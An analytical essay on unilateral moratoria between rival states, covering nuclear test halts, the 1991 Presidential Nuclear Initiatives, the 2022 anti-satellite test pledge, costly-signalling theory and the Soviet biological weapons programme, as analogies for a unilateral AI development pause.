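# Unilateral moratoria between rivals: nuclear tests, tactical nuclear weapons, anti-satellite missiles and the case of an AI pause

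## Three acts of restraint and what makes restraint costly

A unilateral moratorium is a halt to an activity that one state declares for itself without a treaty, usually keeping the freedom to start again. States have declared such halts, and made other one-sided cuts, mainly in nuclear and space weapons. Each move raises the question of whether the rival will believe it, follow it or take advantage of it. A unilateral AI pause raises the same question. In such a pause, one country halts or slows development of the most capable AI systems without a matching commitment from its rivals. Much of the evidence on how rivals respond comes from three moves that Moscow and Washington made between 1985 and 2022.

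On 29 July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear test explosions from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped testing. He extended the halt several times. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, count more than 20 US tests during the 19 months in which the Soviet Union held none.

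Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range arms meant for battlefield or naval use, while strategic ones are aimed at the rival's homeland. On 27 September 1991 US President George H. W. Bush announced on live television that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove the naval ones from its ships and attack submarines, and cancel several missile programmes. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush added a second set of measures in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, replied the next day. These exchanges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The US stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018), but how far Moscow carried out its side remains uncertain.

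On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the ground, sea or air to a satellite and destroy it. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) described the United States as the first nation to make this commitment. Harris called on all other nations to join, but Russia and China responded negatively.

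| Move | Announced | What the state gave up | Did the rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear test moratorium | 29 July 1985; in force from 6 August 1985 to February 1987 | All nuclear test explosions | No. The United States went on testing |
| US Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | 27 September 1991 and 28 January 1992 | Ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, naval tactical weapons at sea, several strategic programmes | Yes. Gorbachev on 5 October 1991, Yeltsin on 29 January 1992 |
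| US anti-satellite test pledge | 18 April 2022 | Destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles | No. Neither Russia nor China had done so by 2026 |

### How a moratorium differs from a treaty

A treaty binds both sides at once. Negotiators agree on a text, legislatures ratify it and, under stricter treaties, inspectors check that each side complies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was the first US–Soviet nuclear agreement to provide for intrusive on-site inspections. A state can declare a moratorium without any of these steps. It takes on no legal duty and can end the moratorium with another announcement.

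Koch calls the 1991 measures unilateral-reciprocal, meaning that a state takes a step on its own while inviting its rival to take a comparable one. Such steps vary in how much they depend on the rival's response. Gorbachev made the extension of his 1985 test halt depend on American conduct, whereas Bush was ready to carry out most of the 1991 measures whatever Moscow did. A rival reciprocates when it responds with a comparable act of restraint, so a counter-offer does not count. The Reagan administration responded to the Soviet halt by inviting a Soviet team to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, which was a proposal about verification and did not limit American testing.

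Destroying weapons goes further than halting tests, because a state that stops testing still has its test site, weapons scientists and warheads. Bush's 1991 package included both reversible and irreversible steps. The United States destroyed about 2,100 nuclear artillery shells and warheads for the short-range Lance missile, some 1,700 of which it had kept in Europe, and roughly half of its naval tactical weapons. It stored the rest of the naval weapons, including all its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a later president could have sent them back to sea.

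Speed is the main attraction of acting alone. Washington and Moscow signed the START treaty on strategic arms in July 1991, more than a decade after negotiations began. The Nixon administration concluded the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but it entered into force only in December 1990. Bush, by contrast, announced his cuts some five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow raised alarm about who controlled Soviet warheads, and neither he nor Gorbachev had to wait for negotiators or ratification. Bidgood and Revill see a further advantage for states with different arsenals, since each can choose cuts that fit its own forces. They also find that governments turn to unilateral steps when distrust rules out joint action, so states often try the method in the conditions least favourable to it.

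Its weaknesses come from the same informality. The rival has no obligation to respond, and without agreed inspections it has to rely on national technical means (its own satellites, seismometers and other sensors), which detect an underground explosion or a cloud of orbital debris far more easily than a warhead moved between bunkers. NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear security, credits the 1991 initiatives with the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, but notes that it is hard for outsiders to establish whether the two countries complied or intend to continue complying.

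The other standing worry is that a moratorium can be reversed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, which officials under Reagan remembered. Gorbachev's halt was no harder to reverse. In a memorandum of 8 December 1986, five senior Soviet officials proposed announcing that month that Soviet tests would resume after the first American explosion of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986).

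### Sunk costs and tied hands

Rivals learn little from each other's promises, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promises as one that meant to keep them. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that reveal a state's intentions or beliefs because a state that lacked them would have too much to lose by acting the same way. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), the standard account, separates two mechanisms by which cost makes a signal credible.

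A sunk cost is a loss the state takes when it sends the signal, whatever happens later. Fearon's example is mobilising troops in a crisis, which uses up money whether or not war follows. A state ties its hands when it sends a signal that will hurt it only if it later breaks its word. For example, a leader who abandons a public commitment loses standing with voters at home, a penalty Fearon calls an audience cost.

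Fearon was writing about threats, where the doubt is whether a state will fight, but his two mechanisms also apply to restraint, where the doubt is whether it will hold back. A government that dismantles its nuclear artillery shells has sunk a cost, since it cannot recover the shells if the rival cheats. A vice president who tells the world that her country will not blow up satellites has tied its hands a little, because the country's reputation will suffer if it tests again, but it loses nothing by making the pledge itself.

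Let *B* be what a sincere state gains if its rival believes it, and *C* what it loses by sending the signal; let *B′* and *C′* be the same quantities for a state that means to deceive. The rival can use the signal to distinguish the two only if *C* < *B* and *C′* > *B′*, so that sending it is worthwhile only for the sincere state. With a tied-hands signal, the sincere state loses almost nothing, so the signal works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds what the deceiver would gain by breaking it.

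A large sacrifice therefore doesn't prove by itself that a state is sincere. If restraint requires the same sacrifice from a sincere state and a deceptive one, and the deceptive state has more to gain from being trusted, it would accept any sacrifice the sincere state would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this objection in discussing how the United States might reassure others that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that expected to dominate its rivals later would gladly make sacrifices now to keep them calm. The argument assumes an extreme gain, which Patell and Guest doubt is attainable. With ordinary weapons, the sacrifice can be greater for the deceptive state, because a state that plans to attack loses more by giving up the means of attack. Bayesian models of reassurance build on that difference.

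Few real signals are pure cases of either mechanism. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more to Fearon's pair. Installment costs are those a state will incur in the future whatever its rival does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are up-front costs that the state can recover by doing as it said. For restraint, Patell and Guest suggest that a country put money in escrow and get it back if it keeps its promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sorted AI policies by these mechanisms, classing public commitments to test models as tied hands and licensing requirements as sunk costs.

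A test moratorium is closest to an installment cost. The state forgoes more tests each month but can resume testing, so the rival has to guess how long the restraint will last. In Quek's experiments, signals with low sunk, tied-hands or installment costs were no more credible than signals with no cost, and credibility rose only when those costs were high. Only reducible costs made a signal more credible at low levels. If governments judge signals in a similar way, a rival will trust a token act of restraint about as much as a speech promising restraint.

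In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that in practice leaders avoid tying their hands because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war. Reiter's evidence concerns commitments to fight, but the Soviet halt fits the pattern rather well, since Gorbachev decided whether to extend it each time it was due to expire.

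### What a state can lose by stopping first

Costs of restraint come in several kinds, and a rival may notice some of them and miss others.

- Military capability forgone is the most direct. Gorbachev named it himself when he extended the halt in August 1986: without tests, he said, nuclear weapons cannot be upgraded, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported.
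- Money goes on dismantling and guarding weapons, and a cancelled programme takes its past spending with it.
- Domestic political standing is at risk when the rival does not follow. In a bulletin among the papers of the Reagan Library (1986), US analysts of foreign broadcasts observed that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public, and thought he might face pressure to resume testing.
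- Allies may lose confidence in a protector that gives up weapons on its own. Dick Cheney, Bush's defence secretary, and his staff regarded the tactical weapons based forward on land and at sea as essential to reassuring allies, although several NATO governments already wanted the land-based ones gone.
- Position lost if the rival continues differs from capability forgone in that its size depends on the other side. A halt that both observe may leave the balance where it was; a halt that only one observes shifts it month by month. In AI the thing at stake is the lead, meaning how many months a rival would need, at its present pace, to reach the leading country's current capability.

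Restraint can also save money, which makes it a weaker signal. In September 1991, shortly before Bush spoke, the US Senate voted against funding two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, and Bush's initiative cancelled all three. Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Soviet party's defence industry department, estimated that Gorbachev's reply would save about 11 billion roubles. A hostile government short of cash would have made some of the same cuts, so a suspicious rival could learn little about intentions from them. But the savings gave the rival some evidence about how long the restraint would last, because a state that saves money by holding back has a reason to continue that does not depend on goodwill.

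Whatever its cost, a halt can be meant to show peaceful intentions or fear of the activity itself. Gorbachev gave the first reason in September 1985, when he told *Time* magazine that he wanted to break a vicious circle and get arms talks out of a dead end. Harris gave the second in 2022. "These tests are dangerous, and we will not conduct them," she said, after explaining that a fragment of debris as small as a grain of sand could do serious damage in orbit.

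A rival may believe one of these and not the other. Moscow could agree that debris endangers all satellites, including its own, and still suspect Washington's motives for raising the issue. The two beliefs would also lead to different behaviour in an AI pause. If Beijing concluded only that the United States was peaceful, it would have less to fear from American AI but no new reason to slow its own. If it concluded that American leaders had given up part of a valuable lead because they feared the systems, rather than because they lacked money or chips, it would have reason to re-examine its own systems, even if it trusted Washington no more than before.

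## The case that a costly first step can change a rival's mind

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, made the best-known case for moving first. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) set out a strategy called GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Osgood observed that the superpowers already answered each other's moves. When one built a new weapon, the other did too, although no agreement required it. In October 1961 he told Tocsin, a Harvard peace group, that the same habit offered some hope of reversing the process, as the student newspaper reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

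Osgood expected restraint to work by lowering fear. Four decades later, the political scientist Andrew Kydd used game theory to reach a similar conclusion. He worked out when a costly signal can reassure even a rival that expects the worst. His work complements Osgood's account of how to conduct a series of steps by explaining how much a state must give up in taking them.

### Osgood's rules for moving first

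Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland, Oregon, magazine, quoted six of the ground rules in Osgood's book. A state that follows them publicly announces each step before taking it and describes the step as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. The rival is then less likely to mistake a cut for a technical delay. The state also has to carry out each step as announced and on schedule.

Each announcement explicitly invites the rival to respond in some form, but the state goes ahead whether or not the rival accepts. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), an early critique of the strategy by the sociologist Horowitz, describes a stricter version, in which a step is genuine only if the state demands no matching act before or after it. A demand turns the step into a bargaining offer, which a suspicious rival can refuse without learning anything about the state that made it.

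Osgood wanted the steps to continue for a considerable time, even if the rival did nothing or tension rose elsewhere. A government that expects a trick will wait to see whether the restraint lasts, so a state that gives up after a few weeks confirms the suspicion. He also wanted cultural, scientific, economic and legal moves alongside military ones, and he wanted the rival to be unable to guess the next move before its announcement. He thought pretence would fail because allies and enemies would soon see through it.

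Osgood's remaining conditions limit the danger to the state that moves first. That state takes greater risks only as its rival responds, so a rival that accepts a small concession without reciprocating does not receive a larger one. The first mover also keeps enough strength throughout to deter an attack. Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood's expanded list of ten criteria, published in 1980, put much greater emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defects.

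Supporters of GRIT point to the summer of 1963. In a speech at American University in June, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed to install a hotline. The Soviet Union held no atmospheric tests while negotiators worked on a treaty to ban them.

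Kennedy probably wasn't following Osgood. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book twice, once as a gift from someone in Ann Arbor, which shows only that the book reached the White House. But if GRIT is right, the same moves should produce the same response whether or not the leader making them has read Osgood, and in 1963 they produced it quickly.

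The thaw had stalled by the autumn. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the account that the Clinton St. Quarterly article follows, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave several reasons. The administration thought public hopes were running too high, West Germany objected, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to make offers of its own, so Washington had to match them or be seen to end the thaw. Etzioni took this as a sign that the method had worked better than the US government wanted. A less generous reading of the same facts is that neither side had yet given up anything it could not take back, and that the exchange ended when it seemed likely to require larger concessions.

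### What a suspicious rival can learn from restraint

Small, reversible gestures may not reassure a suspicious government, because a hostile state could make them too. GRIT doesn't solve this problem, but Kydd's model addresses it. In the model, the rival does not know whether the state that moves first is a security-seeker, which would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, or an advantage-seeker, which would rather exploit it. Trust is the probability the rival assigns to that state being a security-seeker. An act of restraint raises trust if security-seekers are more likely to perform it than advantage-seekers are.

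Suppose a rival initially sees a 30% chance that the other side is a security-seeker and a 70% chance that it is an advantage-seeker. If security-seekers show restraint 80% of the time and advantage-seekers 40% of the time, then in 100 such cases, 24 security-seekers and 28 advantage-seekers would show restraint on average. A rival that sees restraint should therefore put the chance that it faces a security-seeker at 24 out of 52, or 46%. Now suppose restraint requires so large a sacrifice that only 5% of advantage-seekers would accept it, while 80% of security-seekers still would. The average number of advantage-seekers showing restraint falls to 3.5, and the rival's estimate rises to 87%.

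A rival starts with a belief *p* that the other state is a security-seeker. Security-seekers restrain themselves with probability *s*, and advantage-seekers with probability *a*. After an act of restraint, the rival's belief becomes *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*). The table shows the results for two rivals, one far more suspicious than the other, with *s* fixed at 80%.

| How often advantage-seekers would take the step | Belief after restraint, starting from 30% | Belief after restraint, starting from 5% |
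|---|---|---|
| 80% (as often as security-seekers) | 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 46% | 10% |
| 5% | 87% | 46% |

A step that persuades a wary rival can therefore leave a deeply hostile one unconvinced, even if both reason correctly from the same evidence. Declining the step also changes a rival's beliefs. If only 5% of advantage-seekers would take it, a rival that put the chance of facing a security-seeker at 30% would lower it to 8% after the state declined, even though one in five security-seekers would also decline.

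The formula gives some support to Osgood's long series of small moves. The shift in the rival's belief depends on the ratio of *s* to *a*, which is 2 in the weaker case and 16 in the stronger one. Since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, four weak steps would shift its belief as much as one strong step, provided that each gives the rival new evidence. That condition is hard to meet, because an advantage-seeker that had decided to pretend to cooperate for a year would take all four steps, and the rival would learn little after the first.

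### Too small to prove anything, too large to risk

Advantage-seekers restrain themselves less often because they have more to give up. In the model, both types suffer equally if they cooperate and are exploited, but only the advantage-seeker would have preferred to exploit the other side. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) states more generally that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. The article uses this idea to discuss Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, which Alan Collins has interpreted through GRIT.

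*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model with simple numbers. A security-seeker gets 2 points if both sides cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect, and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. An advantage-seeker gets 2 for defecting while the other cooperates and 1 for mutual cooperation, and its other payoffs are the same. If the countries play once, a security-seeker with trust *t* can expect 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it cooperates only when *t* is at least 50%. It would defect at 46% trust, just below that threshold, and cooperate at 87%.

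Kydd's game has two rounds, and the first lets the players build trust before the main one. Both sides choose at the same time, see what the other did, and choose again. Let α be the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's, and let *t* be the level of trust. If α is below 2*t*, an advantage-seeker will at least sometimes cooperate in the first round in order to exploit a trusting partner in the second. If *t* is under 50% and α is above 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), a security-seeker finds it too dangerous to cooperate in the first round. With these payoffs and trust at 30%, the first round cleanly separates the two types when its stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second.

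Such a range exists at every level of trust above zero, and Kydd concluded that two security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other. Offensive realists disagree, holding that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must therefore assume the worst. They argue that a hostile state could fake any signal a frightened state would dare to send. The arithmetic partly supports them, because with trust at 10% the workable range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of a test halt that precisely.

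To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Yoder and Haynes had 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University. Each player knew their own type and the odds that their partner was a security-seeker, which the experimenters set at one in three, one in two or two in three. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to double them. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

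A cooperative opening move was evidence that a player was a security-seeker, and it was stronger evidence when the stakes were higher. Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the opening stakes were in the middle, as Kydd's argument implies.

These pairs still failed to cooperate far more often than they should have. Across all levels of trust, just over 40% cooperated in the second round at the best opening stakes, and even with high initial trust, cooperation peaked at 54%. When initial trust was low, 60–80% failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Excessive suspicion was part of the problem. Among security-seekers who should have risked cooperation, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with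 79% for those who took the risk.

Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials may reason better than students, but officials also have a harder task. The Purdue players knew the exact stakes and saw what their partner had done, while a government watching a rival's moratorium has to estimate how much the rival is giving up and whether the halt is real.

### How the superpowers responded to each other

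Historical data offer another test, at least of Osgood's premise that rivals answer in kind. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. They used three sets of events data, which record what one government did or said to another and score each event by how cooperative or hostile it was. Three countries yield six series, one for each country's conduct towards each of the others, such as Washington's towards Moscow.

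They analysed the series with vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. For American conduct towards the Soviet Union the equation has roughly this form:

*US conduct now = b × past US conduct + c × past Soviet conduct + effects of the other four series + error*

A positive *b* means that Washington tends to keep doing what it was doing, which Goldstein and Freeman call policy inertia. A positive *c* means that Washington reciprocates, becoming friendlier after Moscow does. The remaining terms measure triangular effects, such as a change in American policy towards Moscow after a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing.

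Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and concluded that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced six cooperative initiatives, from the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai's overture at the Bandung conference in 1955 to Gorbachev's test moratorium and his Vladivostok speech of 1986. In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they described the behaviour of all three governments as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Such routine can make a rival slow to change policy whatever the other side does, so a few weeks of silence are weak evidence about whether it will respond. This is a good reason for anyone planning a moratorium to follow Osgood's rule of persisting.

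These results support Osgood's premise better than they support the case for a large unilateral concession. The same *c* applies to friendly and hostile acts, so governments return both, and Osgood would expect to see an arms race in such data. The estimates also describe average responses to all diplomatic acts, few of which are major sacrifices. And they measure conduct, which can change without any change in belief. A government may return a courtesy because it wants a summit and still think as badly of its rival as before.

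Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) give a further reason for caution in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*. They applied the same method to 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but this reciprocity did not predict whether relations would improve over the long run. Lasting cooperation grew only where states responded to each other or to American actions, and many states that did respond remained enemies.

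### The attempt to revive GRIT

Bidgood argued in 2021 that GRIT could bring the United States and Russia back to nuclear negotiations, citing Kennedy and George H. W. Bush as presidents who had used the approach. Bidgood expected the pandemic to force cuts in military budgets, which would make self-restraint easier to adopt. More than two states could also take part, since each would choose its own steps.

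Cuts that a state makes because it is short of money reveal little about its intentions, as with the savings of 1991, and the nuclear powers are not now under financial pressure to show restraint. Bidgood and Revill (2026) observe that these states are modernising their arsenals and in some cases enlarging them. They think rivals may be less likely to reciprocate unilateral nuclear steps until support for those programmes levels off. To improve the odds, they recommend steps that are costly and hard to reverse, which Kydd's reasoning also favours.

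Unlike Osgood, they advise governments to raise an initiative privately with the rival before announcing it, so that it looks less like propaganda. A statistical study of declassified documents by Min, a political scientist at Stanford University, lends this some support. It found that costly Soviet actions changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve far more than statements did, and that private statements mattered more than public ones. But Min measured whether Washington believed that Moscow would stand firm, and private assurances of goodwill may be less persuasive. A government could still follow both Osgood's advice and theirs by briefing its rival first and then announcing the initiative publicly.

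Bowen's dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), which examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that a rival believes a signal when the leaders who send it put their own political position at risk. A leader who can pass the losses on to the population has less reason to make the policy succeed. On this account, two test halts that involve the same military sacrifice could differ in how well they convince a rival, depending on how badly failure would damage the leader at home.

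GRIT's critics doubt that governments can respond as the theory requires. Horowitz admired the strategy's aims but thought it assumed that the American and Soviet systems were becoming more alike, when ideological rivalry had become part of how American politics worked. He added that officials under stress behave irrationally, and that workers in arms factories might fear for their jobs more than they welcomed peace. Both governments did respond in the summer of 1963, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. The abrupt end of that exchange suggests that domestic politics can stop the process before either side makes a major sacrifice. Other sceptics argue that restraint draws a response mainly when it requires little sacrifice.

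Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, raises a more damaging objection, which Bidgood acknowledges. GRIT does not ensure that a state that behaves well over small matters will do so over large ones, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round. The lower limit on α in Kydd's model reflects the same problem. With trust at 30%, the opening step must be worth at least 60% of what is finally at stake to deter a patient advantage-seeker from playing along, so a step worth 10% is far too small. To learn what kind of rival it faces, a state would have to begin with a larger sacrifice than Osgood's graduated approach suggests, and it would lose more if the rival proved hostile.

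## The case that rivals exploit restraint, or that it gives up nothing

In Kydd's model, a step large enough to convince a hostile rival is also large enough to help one. Some sceptics argue that a hostile rival will benefit from another state's restraint and keep arming. Others argue that governments stop only what they no longer want to do, so a rival learns almost nothing when they stop. Both groups would advise against relying on a unilateral moratorium, but they disagree about how much a state gives up by declaring one.

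### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray gave the most sweeping form of the exploitation argument in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He held that the more reason states have to fight each other, the less willing they are to limit the weapons they would fight with. Once the quarrel fades they agree to limits readily, but by then the limits hardly matter. In his view, arms control that would solve a state's security problems "is either impossible or unimportant", a line Dodge (2026) quotes with approval in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. Trachtenberg (2025) restated the thesis for the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, which takes its title from Gray's subtitle.

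Gray was writing about negotiated agreements, but if his thesis holds for them, it should hold more strongly for a unilateral halt. A hostile state that refuses to limit its weapons in exchange for American limits has even less reason to limit them once Washington has limited its own without getting anything in return.

Dodge argues that rivals exploit restraint. After the Cold War the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and deployed no new warheads, while Russia went on producing warheads and China began a large nuclear build-up. Dodge also cites the naval race before the First World War. British governments wanted the money for social programmes, so they sought an understanding with Germany to slow shipbuilding. On Dodge's account, Berlin kept the talks going mainly to get through a "danger zone" until its fleet was strong enough to deter a British attack.

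However, Dodge's claim that rivals arm for their own political ends and pay little attention to what Washington does is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Soviet Union took advantage of American restraint on missile defence in the 1970s to build more offensive missiles. If a rival ignores American conduct, the United States loses only the capability it gives up, because the rival would have built the same force anyway. Restraint does more harm if the rival responds by building faster. To show that a rival exploited restraint, a sceptic therefore needs evidence that its pace changed after the restraint began. The Chinese build-up is weak evidence of this, since the missile fields Dodge cites came to light in 2021, almost three decades after the last American nuclear test.

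Gray also holds that arms control reflects political relations and cannot alter them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* disputes this, arguing that pursuing restraint can help create or reinforce better relations. The brief thaw of 1963 gives that argument some support, but it doesn't show how a government would get a determined enemy to take part at all, which is Gray's harder question.

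### The nuclear test halt of 1958–61

Sceptics have a more specific example in the test moratorium that officials under Reagan remembered. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and appealed to the other nuclear powers to join it. It had finished its most extensive series of tests only days before. The United States went ahead with its own Hardtack series, and in late September the Soviet Union resumed testing.

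President Dwight Eisenhower had already offered, on 22 August, to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The American and British halts began on 31 October. Time magazine pointed out that they followed a last-minute run of small-weapon tests in Nevada, so weapons development did not stop at once. The Soviet Union continued testing at another site after talks had opened in Geneva, and Eisenhower complained that the United States had left its own series unfinished. Then the Soviet Union stopped too, and none of the three powers held a test for almost three years, although no inspectors policed the halt.

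The halt in nuclear testing set the United States back further the longer it lasted. *Time* reported towards the end of 1959 that it had held up work on smaller thermonuclear weapons and on "clean" bombs, which produce little fallout. The second-generation Minuteman missile would have to wait for its smaller warhead. American scientists had also recalculated the results of an underground test and found that known instruments could not accurately detect such explosions below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. By *Time*'s account, Washington had made large concessions without getting a workable inspection system.

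In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their testing moratoria to the end of the year. Moscow replied that it would not resume testing until somebody else did, which, as Time noted, meant Washington would risk a propaganda loss if it resumed first. In December Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said, "We consider ourselves free to resume nuclear weapons testing," but he promised to announce any resumption in advance and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. His administration planned to resume testing quietly in 1960 unless Soviet negotiators made concessions, but it did not carry out the plan.

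France, an American ally that had never joined the halt, exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and had carried out three more tests by the end of April 1961. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. On 5 September President Kennedy ordered American underground tests to restart. In October the Soviet Union set off two explosions with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons.

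Sceptics argue that tests on this scale need long preparation, so the Soviet government probably decided to hold them well before it announced them, and used the months without testing to prepare. Meanwhile, the United States had delayed its own warheads and had to react.

The episode supports the narrower claim that a rival can choose when an informal halt ends, and that the other side may get almost no warning. The Soviet Union matched American restraint for some 34 months. When it resumed testing, the United States had been free of any pledge for 20 months, and France had met the condition that Moscow set in August 1959, at least on a literal reading of "somebody else". Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides. A Soviet sceptic could likewise have accused the United States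 of exploiting restraint in the spring of 1958, when Moscow stopped testing and Washington went ahead with Hardtack.

### Biological weapons after 1969

The American renunciation of biological weapons looks like a much clearer case of exploitation. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and limit its research to defence. He also backed a British proposal for a treaty banning them and, in February 1970, extended the American ban to toxins. The United States then destroyed its stockpile and converted its facilities to other work, and the press covered both widely.

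Soviet leaders did the opposite at almost the same time. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, they decided in 1969–71 to build a far larger programme around genetic engineering, to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than any found in nature. A secret 1971 edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, whose main provisions it was already violating. The programme became the largest in the world and ran for more than 20 years, until Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it and admitted the violation in 1992.

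That sequence fits the claim that a hostile rival will benefit from the other side's restraint and continue its own programme. Zilinskas also quotes the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who supposedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists must "string along with the capitalists for a while" and keep up their military programmes. But Brezhnev was defending détente in general. Blaming the Soviet expansion on Nixon's decision requires showing that the expansion would have been smaller if the American programme had survived, and there is little evidence for that.

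Zilinskas traces the expansion mainly to two men. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw Soviet biology falling behind after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply the new techniques to weapons. Former colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare, had to defend the programme against officers who thought it useless beside a growing nuclear arsenal.

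Nixon's decision may have helped those officers, because the United States had concluded that such weapons lacked military value. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered them by claiming that Washington had lied and moved its programme into private companies and universities. If Zilinskas is right, Smirnov needed his colleagues to believe that the Americans were continuing their programme, and did not argue that American restraint had given the Soviet Union an opportunity. This reconstruction is partly guesswork, since the Soviet documents remain secret and most of the witnesses were scientists who had no access to top-level decisions.

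Other evidence points to Soviet disbelief. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and complained that it was superficial. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that American work on offensive weapons was continuing. Zilinskas argues that senior intelligence officials would have seen raw reports to the contrary but would not necessarily have passed them on. Bidgood and Revill cite the later judgement of Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them.

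If Rogov is right, a larger sacrifice would not have helped. Kydd's model assumes that a rival sees what the other state has given up and only has to work out why. But Soviet officers doubted that the sacrifice had been made, and some of their institutions had reasons to keep them doubting. The same objection would apply to a moratorium on any activity that a state can hide or move elsewhere.

Soviet diplomats did respond to Nixon's step. They had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American officials noticed signs that this position was shifting. The Soviets then drafted a separate biological treaty, and on 5 August 1971 the two governments put forward identical texts. Nixon's unilateral restraint thus succeeded in helping to produce a convention, but the outcome for weapons was a disaster because Moscow signed the convention and broke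 it.

### Giving up what is no longer wanted

People who make the opposite complaint, that the United States gave up little, also often cite Nixon's decision. The President's Science Advisory Committee had told him that biological weapons acted slowly, stored badly and were unreliable in the field. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great", and the United States still had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with and a substantial stock of chemical weapons. Wright describes the policy as a compromise that renounced the weapons of least military use while preserving the option to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

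Some facts count against this. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the American programme had just come to fruition after 25 years, and large trials had persuaded the army that it could carry out a large-scale attack. The National Security Council disagreed considerably before reaching its decision. The weapons Nixon gave up probably worked, but he did not need them.

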